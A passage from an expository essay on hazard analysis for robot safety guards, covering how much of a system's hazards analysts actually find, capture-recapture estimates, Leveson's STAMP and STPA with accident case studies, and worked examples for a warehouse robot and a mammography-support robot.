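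Together the methods would have identified 55 per cent of the contributors. The figure was 66 per cent for physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions and 33 per cent for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' wrong diagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to find.

This judgement was made on paper by people who already knew what had gone wrong, so hindsight may have made some contributors seem easier to find than they would have been beforehand. But a guard can sometimes work even if nobody has identified the contributor. For example, a pressure limit works whatever raised the pressure.

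Suokas's dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, describes experiments in which analysts studied the same object independently. According to a summary by Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP found 89 per cent of the hazards it was designed to look for, but only 71 per cent of those in accident reports. A method can therefore find most of the hazards within its scope and still miss some that appear in accident reports. More experience did not always help, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

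*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012) examined the FMEA results of hospital teams that analysed how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams left out missed doses, although these were the most frequently reported failure in the hospital trust's own incident database. The teams' method did not lead them to this information.

Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, examined method statements, which describe how workers will carry out a job, from three British construction projects. The highest levels of hazard identification were 89.9 per cent on a nuclear project, 72.8 per cent on a railway project and 66.5 per cent on the third. At most 6.7 per cent of the method statements listed every hazard that they should have. These figures count only hazards that the industry already understood, so any unknown hazard would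 make the true figures lower.

There is much less evidence for robots. The Bristol trials did not measure coverage. Vicentini and colleagues consider their automated search more complete than an average manual assessment, but they give no count from a manual assessment of the same workshop.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Analysts can use two teams' independent lists to estimate how many hazards neither team found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Caseley and colleagues treated one team's hazards as the marked animals and the other team's as the second catch.

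Suppose the first team finds n1 hazards, the second finds n2, and m hazards are on both lists. The first team has then found a share m / n2 of the second team's hazards. If it found the same share of all N hazards, then:

- n1 / N = m / n2
- N = n1 × n2 / m

In their example, the teams find 20 and 30 hazards, with 15 in common. The first team found half of the second team's hazards, so its 20 should be half of the total, which gives N = 40. The two lists together contain 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 different hazards, so an estimated five hazards are on neither list.

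Independent safety auditors compared the two defence contractors' lists midway through the assessment phase and again at the end. The midway figures below exclude optional equipment that the customer later dropped.

| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
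| Estimated to be on neither list | 11.5 | 0.9 |

By this estimate, the first contractor had found 67 per cent of the hazards midway and 85 per cent by the end, while the second had found 49 per cent and then 87 per cent. Some omissions were simple. Only the first contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the second listed inadequate ventilation.

The final estimate of less than one missing hazard looks reassuring, but it assumes that the teams worked independently and that all hazards were equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 100 hazards, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Each team finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, so each list has 54 + 4 = 58 entries. On average, 49 hazards are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives:

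- N = 58 × 58 / 49 ≈ 69

The two lists together contain 67 different hazards, so the estimate implies that about two are missing, but 33 are. Both teams tended to find the same easy hazards, which made m large and N too small. If neither team could find any of the hard hazards, the formula would give exactly 60, with no sign that the other 40 existed.

The two contractors may have missed the same hazards, because they worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Caseley and colleagues count the common requirement and standard among the reasons for confidence in their comparison. Sharing them does make the lists easier to compare, but it also makes common omissions more likely.

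The estimate can also be too high. One contractor listed "human error" where the other had three entries, for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. An auditor who fails to match such entries makes m too small, which raises the estimate. Different auditors made the two comparisons, so some of the apparent improvement may come from differences in how they matched entries.

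Expert teams can share blind spots, so even close agreement between them does not show that a hazard list is complete. At several sites, the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, had pairs of equivalent teams carry out HAZOP studies of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the teams' omissions were independent, both teams would miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of the major scenarios. But two teams using the same method may well miss the same scenario, and comparing their lists would not reveal it.

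### An illustration of how coverage shrinks

A guard can prevent harm from a hazard only if the analysts listed it, the sensors can observe it, the trigger works correctly and an intervention can counter it. As an illustration, suppose the analysts list 85 per cent of the hazards, a level that Caseley and colleagues think may be reasonable early in a project. Suppose also that each of the other three conditions holds for 90 per cent of the hazards that met the previous ones. These three figures are invented. The share of hazards that the guard covers is then:

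- 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62

Of 100 hazards, 85 are on the list. About 77 of those are observable, 69 also have a correct trigger, and 62 also have an effective intervention. If the analysts listed only 55 per cent of the hazards, the share that Suokas and Pyy found for accident contributors, the guard would cover about 40. The calculation gives every hazard equal weight, although some may be far more dangerous than others. It also leaves out other protections, such as those that dealt with the six critical hazards the airport robot's guard did not handle.

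Engineers can improve the last three figures by testing the sensors, triggers and interventions against each hazard on the list. They cannot test the first figure this way because they do not know how many hazards exist. Even if all three components worked perfectly, 15 of the 100 hazards in this example would have no rule of their own, and the guard would stop them only if they happened to trigger a rule written for something else.

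## Accidents in which nothing failed: the STAMP argument

Analysts who look only for things that can break will miss hazards in which nothing breaks. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, Leveson (2004) argues that software has made such hazards more common and that preventing them requires a different explanation of why accidents happen. Leveson named this explanation STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

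### A reactor whose alarm rule worked as written

One of Leveson's examples is an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England, which Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of water into a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave everything it controlled as it was and sound an alarm.

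One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and held all its settings. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water flow, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The alarm rule was a simple protective rule with a trigger (any fault signal) and an intervention (hold everything). Both worked as written. The rule relied on the assumption that the plant could safely stay in whatever state it was in when a fault appeared. This is reasonable while a plant runs steadily, because holding the settings gives the operators time to find the fault. It is false just after the computer adds catalyst, when safety depends on a change that is still under way. In SMOF's terms, the intervention had an unwritten precondition.

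More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, and a second computer with the same rule would have held the same valves. Leveson's remedy is a constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must always open the water valve first. The constraint also has to specify enough water for the amount of catalyst. Some water was flowing during the accident, so a constraint that required only an open valve might still have allowed the reactor to overheat.

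### The premises of the argument

Leveson starts from the claim that safety is an emergent property of a whole system, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact in a particular environment. Engineers can assess a valve's reliability on its own, but they cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

If safety depends on interactions, engineers keep a system safe by placing limits, or constraints, on how its parts can behave together. One of Leveson's examples is that the power must never be on when the access door is open, which is the rule an interlock on an industrial press enforces. An accident happens when a constraint the system needs is missing or inadequately enforced.

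A constraint may not hold because a part breaks, a disturbance comes from outside, or working parts interact harmfully. STAMP therefore includes the accidents that the older methods look for. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes the approach as an extension of the old assumptions about causes, not a replacement for them.

The last premise is historical. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) accepts that preventing component failures worked for the relatively simple electromechanical systems of the past. Engineers could test those systems thoroughly enough to find dangerous interactions, and physical materials limited how complicated a design could become. Software removes that limit, so engineers can build systems whose behaviour they cannot predict under all conditions.

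Leveson also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because investigators have to choose which events to include and how to connect them. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer used "R" for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for what connects the pilot's request to the typing of "R". They include the crew's haste, a chart that labelled Rozo "R" when the computer did not, and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence but suggests a different remedy.

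### The control loop and the process model

In STAMP, control loops enforce constraints. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands called control actions to the process it controls and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, its internal picture of the process's state and how that state can change. Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it and a way to find out its state.

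The same description fits the reactor's computer and the guard on the workshop robot:

| Part of the loop | Reactor computer | Workshop robot's guard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run the reaction within its limits | Limit the speed; stop pushing after contact |
| Control actions | Adjust the catalyst and water flows | Cut the motor, apply the brake |
| Feedback | Signals from sensors around the plant | Wheel speed, bumper switch |
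| Assumption in the process model | After a fault, the present settings are safe | If the switch is open, the robot can move |

The reactor's computer had information about the catalyst, having just added it, but the alarm rule did not use that information.

Leveson attributes most accidents of this kind to a mismatch between a controller's process model and the real process. Sometimes the model is wrong from the start, and sometimes the feedback is missing, late or misleading. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving power, not its position.

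*Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a similar problem with an alarm. A site used its ordinary water supply for firefighting, and a low-pressure alarm alerted staff when they needed to switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The instrument measured pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted it to show whether water was available.

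A process model can also become wrong when the world changes. The designers of early programmable pacemakers assumed patients would be adults who lay quietly while a doctor adjusted the device. When doctors later began fitting pacemakers in children, the original hazard analysis no longer applied.

### Managers and regulators as controllers

STAMP applies the same loop to organisations. Managers control engineers and operators through procedures, budgets and training. Regulators control companies through rules and certification, and legislatures control regulators through laws and funding. Instructions pass down this hierarchy, and feedback returns through test results, inspections and incident reports. Leveson draws separate hierarchies for developing and operating a system, because the people who run a machine need to know what its designers assumed.

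Leveson uses this hierarchy to analyse a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

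The protection system enforced the constraint its designers set, that no liquid may enter the flare, but this worked against another constraint, that gas must be able to escape. According to Leveson, none of the physical protections failed until the vessels gave way.

The operators kept heating the reactor because they thought it was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Both they and the designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell sites. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right written procedures. A better outlet valve would not have corrected any of these problems.

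### How often nothing fails

The reactor and Moerdijk show that such accidents happen, but not how common they are. Leveson claims that such accidents are increasing in number and importance. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) makes the stronger claim that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software behaved as designed and the design was unsafe.

*Out of control* (2003), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, repeats the 1995 edition's analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems. The analysis sorts the incidents by the stage at which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the percentages, which give the approximate number of incidents at each stage.

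| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for 59 per cent, so most primary causes existed before the systems went into service. This supports Leveson's view that making parts more reliable is not enough. But the figures do not give the share of accidents in which nothing failed. A specification may be inadequate because it omits what should happen when a valve sticks, and an accident caused by that omission also involves a stuck valve. Conversely, some incidents in the other rows may have involved no broken part.

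HSE, however, describes the defects behind the incidents as obvious and preventable. This suggests that preventing many of them required more careful use of existing methods, not a new theory of accidents.

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined software errors that could have had significant or catastrophic effects in two NASA spacecraft, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. Lutz traced each error to the human mistake behind it and then to weaknesses in the development process. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved requirements that nobody had identified. Misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft arose mostly between teams.

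Leveson cites Lutz's work to support the claim that most software-related losses come from errors in requirements. But Lutz studied errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo software before the spacecraft flew, so they are not a sample of accidents. The largest group, 52 per cent for Voyager and 47 per cent for Galileo, were functions that did not follow the requirements, and Leveson herself defines a component that breaks its specification as having failed. Lutz's study is therefore good evidence that misunderstood requirements are dangerous, but weaker evidence that dangerous software usually meets its specification.

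A newer count, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, has a similar limitation. It covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, about 90 per cent of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85 per cent of the incidents and stopped or produced no output in the rest. In 40 per cent, code that might have prevented the incident was missing, often because nobody had anticipated the situation. Prokop judged that 16 per cent arose from things the project could not reasonably have known. Only 18 per cent were traditional programming errors.

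Prokop remarks that the software arguably performed exactly as programmed in all 55 cases. This does not mean that every program met its specification, because a program with a typing error also runs exactly as programmed. Nor does it mean that every other part worked. Faulty sensor input contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, so those accidents involved both a failed part and an unsafe response to it.

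Prokop's team collected only incidents in which software behaved unexpectedly, so their collection will contain few accidents caused by worn brakes or cracked pipes, however common these are. To measure how often accidents happen without a failure, researchers would need to take every accident of a given kind over a given period and check whether any part violated its specification. None of these three studies did this.

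Operations Engineer's *safety first 1*, on HSE's review of 100 serious incidents, describes one accident in which no component failed and one caused by a failed interlock. In the first, an engineer climbed into a machine that seemed to have stopped but was only pausing in its automatic cycle. In the second, an engineer opened an interlocked gate and went in, and the machine restarted. The article does not report how many of the 100 incidents were of each kind.

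### Does the argument depend on the word "failure"?

Critics can object that Leveson defines failure too narrowly. Engineers who design industrial safety systems distinguish random failures, such as wear, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, operation or maintenance. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design* uses the term this way, and Risktec's *An introduction to safety-critical software* explains that software fails mainly through systematic errors. By this definition, the batch reactor's specification did fail.

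The same accident can therefore fall into different categories. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight in 1996 after a number became too large for the format its software used to store it. Engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory. Prokop counts this as a programming error. Leveson counts it as an accident without component failure, because the software met its requirements.

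Leveson replies that the word "failure" affects what engineers do next. If they regard an accident as a failure, they tend to add redundancy or look for more reliable parts. This helps with a worn switch but not with a wrong rule, and it can add new problems. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in the flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Leveson also criticises fault trees that contain a box labelled "software fails", because the box does not identify the unsafe behaviour. Her argument against using one word for both kinds of problem is good, but engineers who already separate random from systematic failures have partly accepted it.

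Another objection is that the 2004 paper relies on accidents that Leveson selected and analysed after the fact, including the friendly-fire shooting of two US Army helicopters over Iraq and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. Leveson calls this an informal evaluation. Selected cases cannot establish a frequency or a trend, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that a system is safe if none of its parts fails.

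Counting accidents could not refute STAMP as a whole, because almost any accident fits its categories. In STAMP, even component failures count as results of inadequate control over activities such as design, manufacturing or maintenance. Leveson's stated hypothesis is only that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, and its usefulness depends on what analysts find with it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, points out that a STAMP analysis, like one using the older methods, is valid only within the boundaries that the analysts draw. A very detailed analysis may still persuade people that the system is safe. At Moerdijk, analysts who believed that ethylbenzene was harmless could have drawn every control loop in the plant and still omitted the constraint that mattered.

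### The guard as a second controller

A guard meets all four of Ashby's conditions, so in STAMP it is a controller too. Its process model can therefore be wrong. The workshop robot hit the same leg twice because, under its guard's rule, an open bumper switch meant the robot could safely move.

A guard's process model is usually small, which limits the situations it can distinguish. The workshop guard could not distinguish a person who had left from one still standing just in front of the bumper. Engineers could add a distance sensor, but the guard would then depend on more equipment and more assumptions.

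Adding a guard also puts two controllers in charge of one machine. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry by Jacques Leplat, in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened where activities overlapped, although these areas were a small part of the total. The study concerned people and departments, so the figure does not apply to robots, but the workshop robot had the same kind of problem. Its controller resumed the route after any stop, regardless of why the guard had braked. To work safely with a guard, the controller needs a model of what the guard does.

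A guard and a controller can contain the same false assumption even when they run on separate hardware. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from one specification. More than one version failed on the same case substantially more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. Prokop therefore recommends building a backup from different requirements and testing it separately.

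Prokop's figures also support having a guard. A watchdog timer, which detects that a program has stopped responding, would not normally detect the wrong output that occurred in 85 per cent of the incidents. Restarting the computer would have solved the problem in only four of the 55 incidents. A separate monitor could detect some of the wrong output, although Prokop did not estimate how much. It would be least likely to help where its designers had overlooked the same situation as the programmers.

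Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, warns that protection systems which shut a plant down only after it reaches a dangerous state can draw attention away from removing hazards in the basic design. The batch reactor's control program could have established enough cooling before adding any catalyst. An interlock could have enforced the same constraint by keeping the catalyst valve shut until a meter showed enough water flowing. The interlock would have needed no fault signal, but it would still have relied on the meter and on someone having correctly calculated how much water was enough.

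## STPA applied to a guard, step by step

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method Leveson built on STAMP. Analysts who use it look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then for reasons a controller might give them. A guard is also a controller, so they can apply the method to its commands.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the method in a handbook for engineers. Analysts first identify losses, which are anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. These can include a failed mission as well as injury and damage. Analysts then list hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system, such as "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles". "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this sense because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who start from it may overlook others. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no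 more than about seven to ten hazards at this level. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, so the example becomes "the vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down from each controller and feedback running back up. A line from a guard to a brake means only that the guard can send a command, not that the brake will respond. Drawing the diagram can itself expose problems, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part with no way to resolve them.

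In the third step, analysts go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions. The handbook gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe, with examples from an aircraft's automatic brake:

- Not provided: the brake stays off after landing.
- Provided: the brake comes on during a normal take-off.
- Too early, too late or out of order: the brake comes on too long after touchdown.
- Stopped too soon or applied too long: the brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

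The second type includes commands with the wrong strength or direction, such as braking that pulls the aircraft to one side. The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete.

Every entry must name the real context that makes the command unsafe, not what the controller believes the context to be. "The brake comes on when the computer wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a badly written entry because it assumes one cause and leaves out the others. An entry stays on the list even when a backup exists, so analysts examine a main controller as though it had no guard.

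The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the harm could happen. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command: it may have failed, followed a flawed rule, received a bad instruction from another controller or had a wrong process model. Others explain why a correct command might have no effect, for example because the runway is wet or another controller has overridden it. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure", without the sequence of events around them, which essentially turns the analysis back into an FMEA.

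### Finding the dangerous contexts

STPA's early users had no rigorous procedure for the third step. Thomas (2013) introduced one based on context tables in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. The analyst chooses the variables that matter to a command, lists the combinations of their values, and checks for each combination whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be.

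In a later set of teaching slides, *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thomas applies this to a batch reactor like the one whose alarm rule held the cooling water too low. He considers the command to open the water valve. Not giving the command is hazardous if the catalyst valve is open and the water valve is closed. If both valves are open, the table shows no hazard whether or not the command is given.

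The table would therefore have classed the low water flow in the real accident as harmless, because it allows only "open" and "closed". The slides also go through the four types, and the problem appears there as "stopped too soon", meaning that the computer stops opening the water valve before it is fully open. Thomas already knew about the accident, so the slides are not evidence that analysts would have foreseen it. But they show how much a context table depends on the values the analyst allows each variable to take.

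### A worked example: one robot, one command

This example, including its figures, is fictional. A warehouse robot carries boxes at up to 2 metres per second. Its route runs towards the open edge of a loading dock, turns, and crosses an aisle used by forklift trucks. A main controller plans the route and drives the motor.

A guard on a separate computer has a single command, "full stop", which applies the brake. It observes the wheel speed, the distance to the nearest object ahead (from a laser scanner) and the robot's position (by radio from ceiling beacons). Once the wheel speed reads zero, the guard releases the brake so that the controller can plan a way round the obstacle. An operator with a tablet assigns jobs and can release the brake if it stays on.

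The losses are injury, damage and missed deliveries. The analysts list three hazards:

- H1: the robot does not keep a safe distance from people, objects and the dock edge
- H2: the robot stands still in the forklift aisle
- H3: the robot cannot move although its way is clear

H3 is on the list because missed deliveries count as a loss. It corresponds to the permissiveness requirement in SMOF.

The control structure is small enough to write as a table.

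| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Assign a job; release the brake | Robot's status on the tablet |
| Main controller | Set motor speed; steer | Wheel speed, position, distance ahead |
| Guard | Full stop | Wheel speed, position, distance ahead |

Two weaknesses are already visible. The motor and the brake act on the same wheels, but the guard does not send the controller a message when it applies the brake. The operator can also release the brake from a place where they can't see the robot.

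A context table for the full stop needs at least two variables, where the robot is and what lies within its stopping distance.

| Robot's place | Within stopping distance | Hazardous to stop? | Hazardous not to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the aisle | Nothing | No, if the stop is brief | No |
| Outside the aisle | Person, object or dock edge | No | Yes (H1) |
| In the aisle | Nothing | Yes (H2) | No |
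| In the aisle | Person or object | Yes (H2) | Yes (H1) |

In the last row, both choices are hazardous, so no rule for the full stop can be safe there. Either the guard needs another command, such as reversing, or something else has to keep the robot out of that situation.

The context table does not cover timing or duration, so the analysts also go through the four types.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
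|---|---|---|
| Not provided | 1. The guard does not stop the robot when a person, an object or the dock edge is within stopping distance | H1 |
| Provided | 2. The guard stops the robot in the aisle | H2 |
| Too late | 3. The guard stops the robot when the remaining distance is already too short | H1 |
| Too early | 4. The guard stops the robot in the aisle for an obstacle beyond it, when the robot still had room to drive clear | H2 |
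| Stopped too soon | 5. The guard releases the brake while the robot is still moving towards a person, an object or the edge | H1 |
| Applied too long | 6. The guard keeps the brake on while the robot is pressing someone against a shelf | H1 |
| Applied too long | 7. The guard keeps the brake on after the danger has passed | H2 or H3 |

The order of commands would matter if the guard also had to switch off the motor, but here it has only one command.

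### Tracing two entries to their causes

Entry 3, the late stop, can come from an old position estimate. The brake slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so stopping from full speed takes 1 metre. The guard and the brake take a quarter of a second to react, during which the robot covers another 0.5 metres. The engineers therefore set the guard to stop the robot 1.5 metres from the dock edge.

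Suppose the radio link drops and the guard keeps using the last position it received, which put the edge 3 metres ahead. One second later, the robot has travelled 2 metres. The edge is now 1 metre away and the robot can no longer stop in time, but in the guard's process model the edge is still 3 metres away.

One remedy is for the guard to reject any position more than 0.2 seconds old and stop the robot if no newer one arrives. The robot can travel 0.4 metres in that time, so the trigger distance has to increase to 1.9 metres. But the new rule can cause entry 2. If the link drops while the robot is crossing the aisle, the guard will stop it in front of the forklifts. An exception for the aisle would leave the robot driving without a known position. The protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a rule that forklifts slow down at the crossing.

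Entry 5, the early release, can happen on a wet floor. The guard brakes for a person, the wheels lock, and the robot slides. The wheel sensor correctly reports that the wheels are not turning. The guard's rule treats this as a standstill and releases the brake. The controller's target is still 2 metres per second, so it responds to the zero reading with full power. Every part has met its specification. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar scenario for the aircraft brake, whose computer may register a standstill if the wheel speed signals briefly reach zero during anti-skid braking.

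A correct full stop can also fail because the controller counteracts the brake. When the guard brakes, the controller detects that the robot is slower than planned and increases the motor's power. If the motor can push with half the brake's strength, the robot slows by only 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.5 metres before the brake takes hold, then needs another 2 metres to stop. If the guard brakes 1.5 metres from an obstacle, the robot will hit it at about 1.4 metres per second.

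The analysts turn these scenarios into constraints, most of which concern someone or something other than the guard.

| Who or what must comply | Constraint | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Stop the robot if its position is more than 0.2 seconds old | 1, 3 |
| Guard | Keep the brake on until a measurement other than wheel speed confirms that the robot is still | 5 |
| Main controller | Set the motor to zero whenever the guard brakes, and wait for permission to restart | 5, and the fight with the brake |
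| Main controller | Enter the aisle only if there is room to leave it on the far side | 2, 4 |
| Operator | Look at the robot before releasing its brake | 5 |
| Operator | Free a trapped person with a release lever on the robot, which the designers must provide | 6 |
| Forklift drivers | Approach the crossing slowly enough to stop | 2, 7 |

### What an FMEA of the same guard would find

An FMEA would start from the guard's parts: the scanner, the radio receiver, the wheel sensor, the computer and the brake. It would identify most of the same unsafe control actions, but only as effects of a part failing.

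| Unsafe control action | Cause an FMEA would find | Cause with no failed part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3. Stop missing or late | The receiver freezes; the scanner goes blind | Heavy radio traffic delays the position messages |
| 2. Stop in the aisle | The brake grips without a command | The guard detects a real person ahead |
| 4. Stop too early | The scanner reads too short a distance | The engineers set one trigger distance for the whole site |
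| 5. Brake released too soon | The wheel sensor wrongly reads zero | The wheels lock and the robot slides |
| 6. Brake held on a trapped person | The brake jams | The brake holds as designed |
| 7. Brake held after the danger has passed | The release signal gets lost | The operator is busy with another robot |

The two columns of causes suggest different remedies. An engineer who knows only that the wheel sensor might fail may add a second sensor, but both will read zero when the wheels lock. The conflict between the motor and the brake would not appear in an FMEA of the guard, because no part of the guard fails and the main controller is not one of its parts. An analyst might still notice the conflict, but FMEA would not prompt them to look for it.

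STPA also depends on what the analysts know. Entries 2 and 4 exist only because someone listed standing still in the forklift aisle as a hazard. An analyst who did not know about the forklifts could fill in all four types for the full stop and find nothing wrong with stopping.

### A factory vehicle guarded by scanners

Leveson and Thomas include a real analysis of a similar guard, from Nathaniel Peper's 2017 master's thesis at MIT. An aircraft factory was introducing powered vehicles that carry large aircraft parts through areas where people work. An operator drives each vehicle with a handheld control, and safety scanners are meant to stop it before it hits anything. Eight of the company's specialists carried out the STPA over three weeks. It took about 300 hours of work in total, but the whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time.

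The analysis examined the operator's drive command, not the scanners' stop. One unsafe control action was driving when the movement would bring the vehicle too close to an object. In some scenarios for this action, the scanners did not help. An obstacle could be level with the load, above the scanners' field of view, or it could enter the field faster than the vehicle could react. The scanners could also detect the obstacle correctly while an overloaded processor delayed the stop.

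In another scenario, someone has switched the scanners off. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed scanners that malfunctioned and held up production. The vehicle would drive normally without the scanners and give no warning, so the next operator could rely on them without knowing they were off. The team proposed a warning light or tone to tell everyone nearby when the scanners are off.

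The analysis also showed that the motors had no way to detect resistance. If the vehicle ran into something the scanners had missed, it would keep pushing at full force until the operator changed the command. The team therefore considered having the motors stop when they met resistance. The stop would come too late to keep the vehicle at a safe distance, but it could make an accident less severe.

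### A robot that holds patients during a mammogram

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with SHARD, the variant of HAZOP for software that the Bristol team used on its robot waiter. The paper analyses MammoBot, a research prototype at the University of York. Its two arms support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions that breast X-rays require. Radiographers cannot hold the patients because of the radiation.

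MammoBot has several layers of protection. Checks block each stage of the procedure until its conditions are met, the patient or the radiographer can stop the arms by voice or through the controls, and a separate emergency stop disables the motors. The design cannot rely on keeping people at a distance, because the robot has to hold the patient.

The researchers worked with radiographers, roboticists and a spinal injuries charity to draw the procedure as a diagram with eight main stages, and wrote 19 requirements for the robot. They then applied SHARD's guide words to the actions and decisions in the diagram. They used STPA only for commands and other actions by the radiographer and the patient, because SHARD had already covered the technical faults. With STPA they identified 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of which they rated as high hazards, and seven common user errors, such as trusting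 the automation too much.

The two methods found different problems with the stop request. With SHARD, the team considered what could go wrong after someone asks the robot to stop. Speech recognition might miss the word, the software might respond too slowly, or the stop might reach only some of the motors. They rated all three as high hazards, and an unintended stop as low. With STPA, they considered why a patient in distress might ask too late or not at all, for example because of fear or difficulty communicating. The SHARD findings led to a separate high-priority channel for stop requests, and the STPA findings led to recommendations for a stop signal that takes little effort and a channel that is always active.

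All 19 requirements changed, and the researchers added eight more. They recorded which method prompted each change.

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed requirements | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |

These counts show that a descendant of HAZOP found many timing and sequence problems that could occur without any component failing. They don't show which method is better, because the team applied the two methods to different parts of the problem.

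Several requirements changed because a person or the robot might act at the wrong moment. The original specification required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second, but a robot that met this target could start moving before the patient was ready. This limit now applies only after start-up is complete, the patient's posture is valid and the patient is ready. The arms may help with positioning only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms, all at the same time. After any interruption, the system must repeat its checks before the arms can move again.

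Other changes, all of which came from STPA, deal with people misreading the state of the system. Originally, the robot was only required to provide feedback during adjustments. It must now display its current state, any checks still pending and the reason for a delay. It must also indicate when an automated decision, such as its estimate of the patient's posture, is still provisional. At each stage, it must be clear whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving on.

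One new requirement should have its own STPA. After a fault or an interruption, the arms must move to a safe posture with low force and low rigidity. But the SHARD analysis rates releasing a patient who still relies on the arms as a high hazard, because the patient could lose balance. The requirement is therefore safe only if the relaxed arms can still support the patient. The team applied STPA only to what people do. If they had also applied the four types of unsafe control action to the robot's command to relax its arms, they would have had to consider this situation.

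Stefanakos and colleagues based their analysis on a model of the procedure and expert judgement, not on a robot in clinical use. They treat the new requirements as a starting point for testing and have yet to find out whether a minimum waiting time or a clearer display reduces mistakes.

### Which constraints a guard can enforce

Some of STPA's results translate directly into a guard's rules. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) proposes a way to turn unsafe control actions into formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes what must be true over a sequence of events. For the delivery robot, one such rule would be:

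- always: if the robot is moving towards the dock edge and the edge is less than 1.9 metres away, the brake is on

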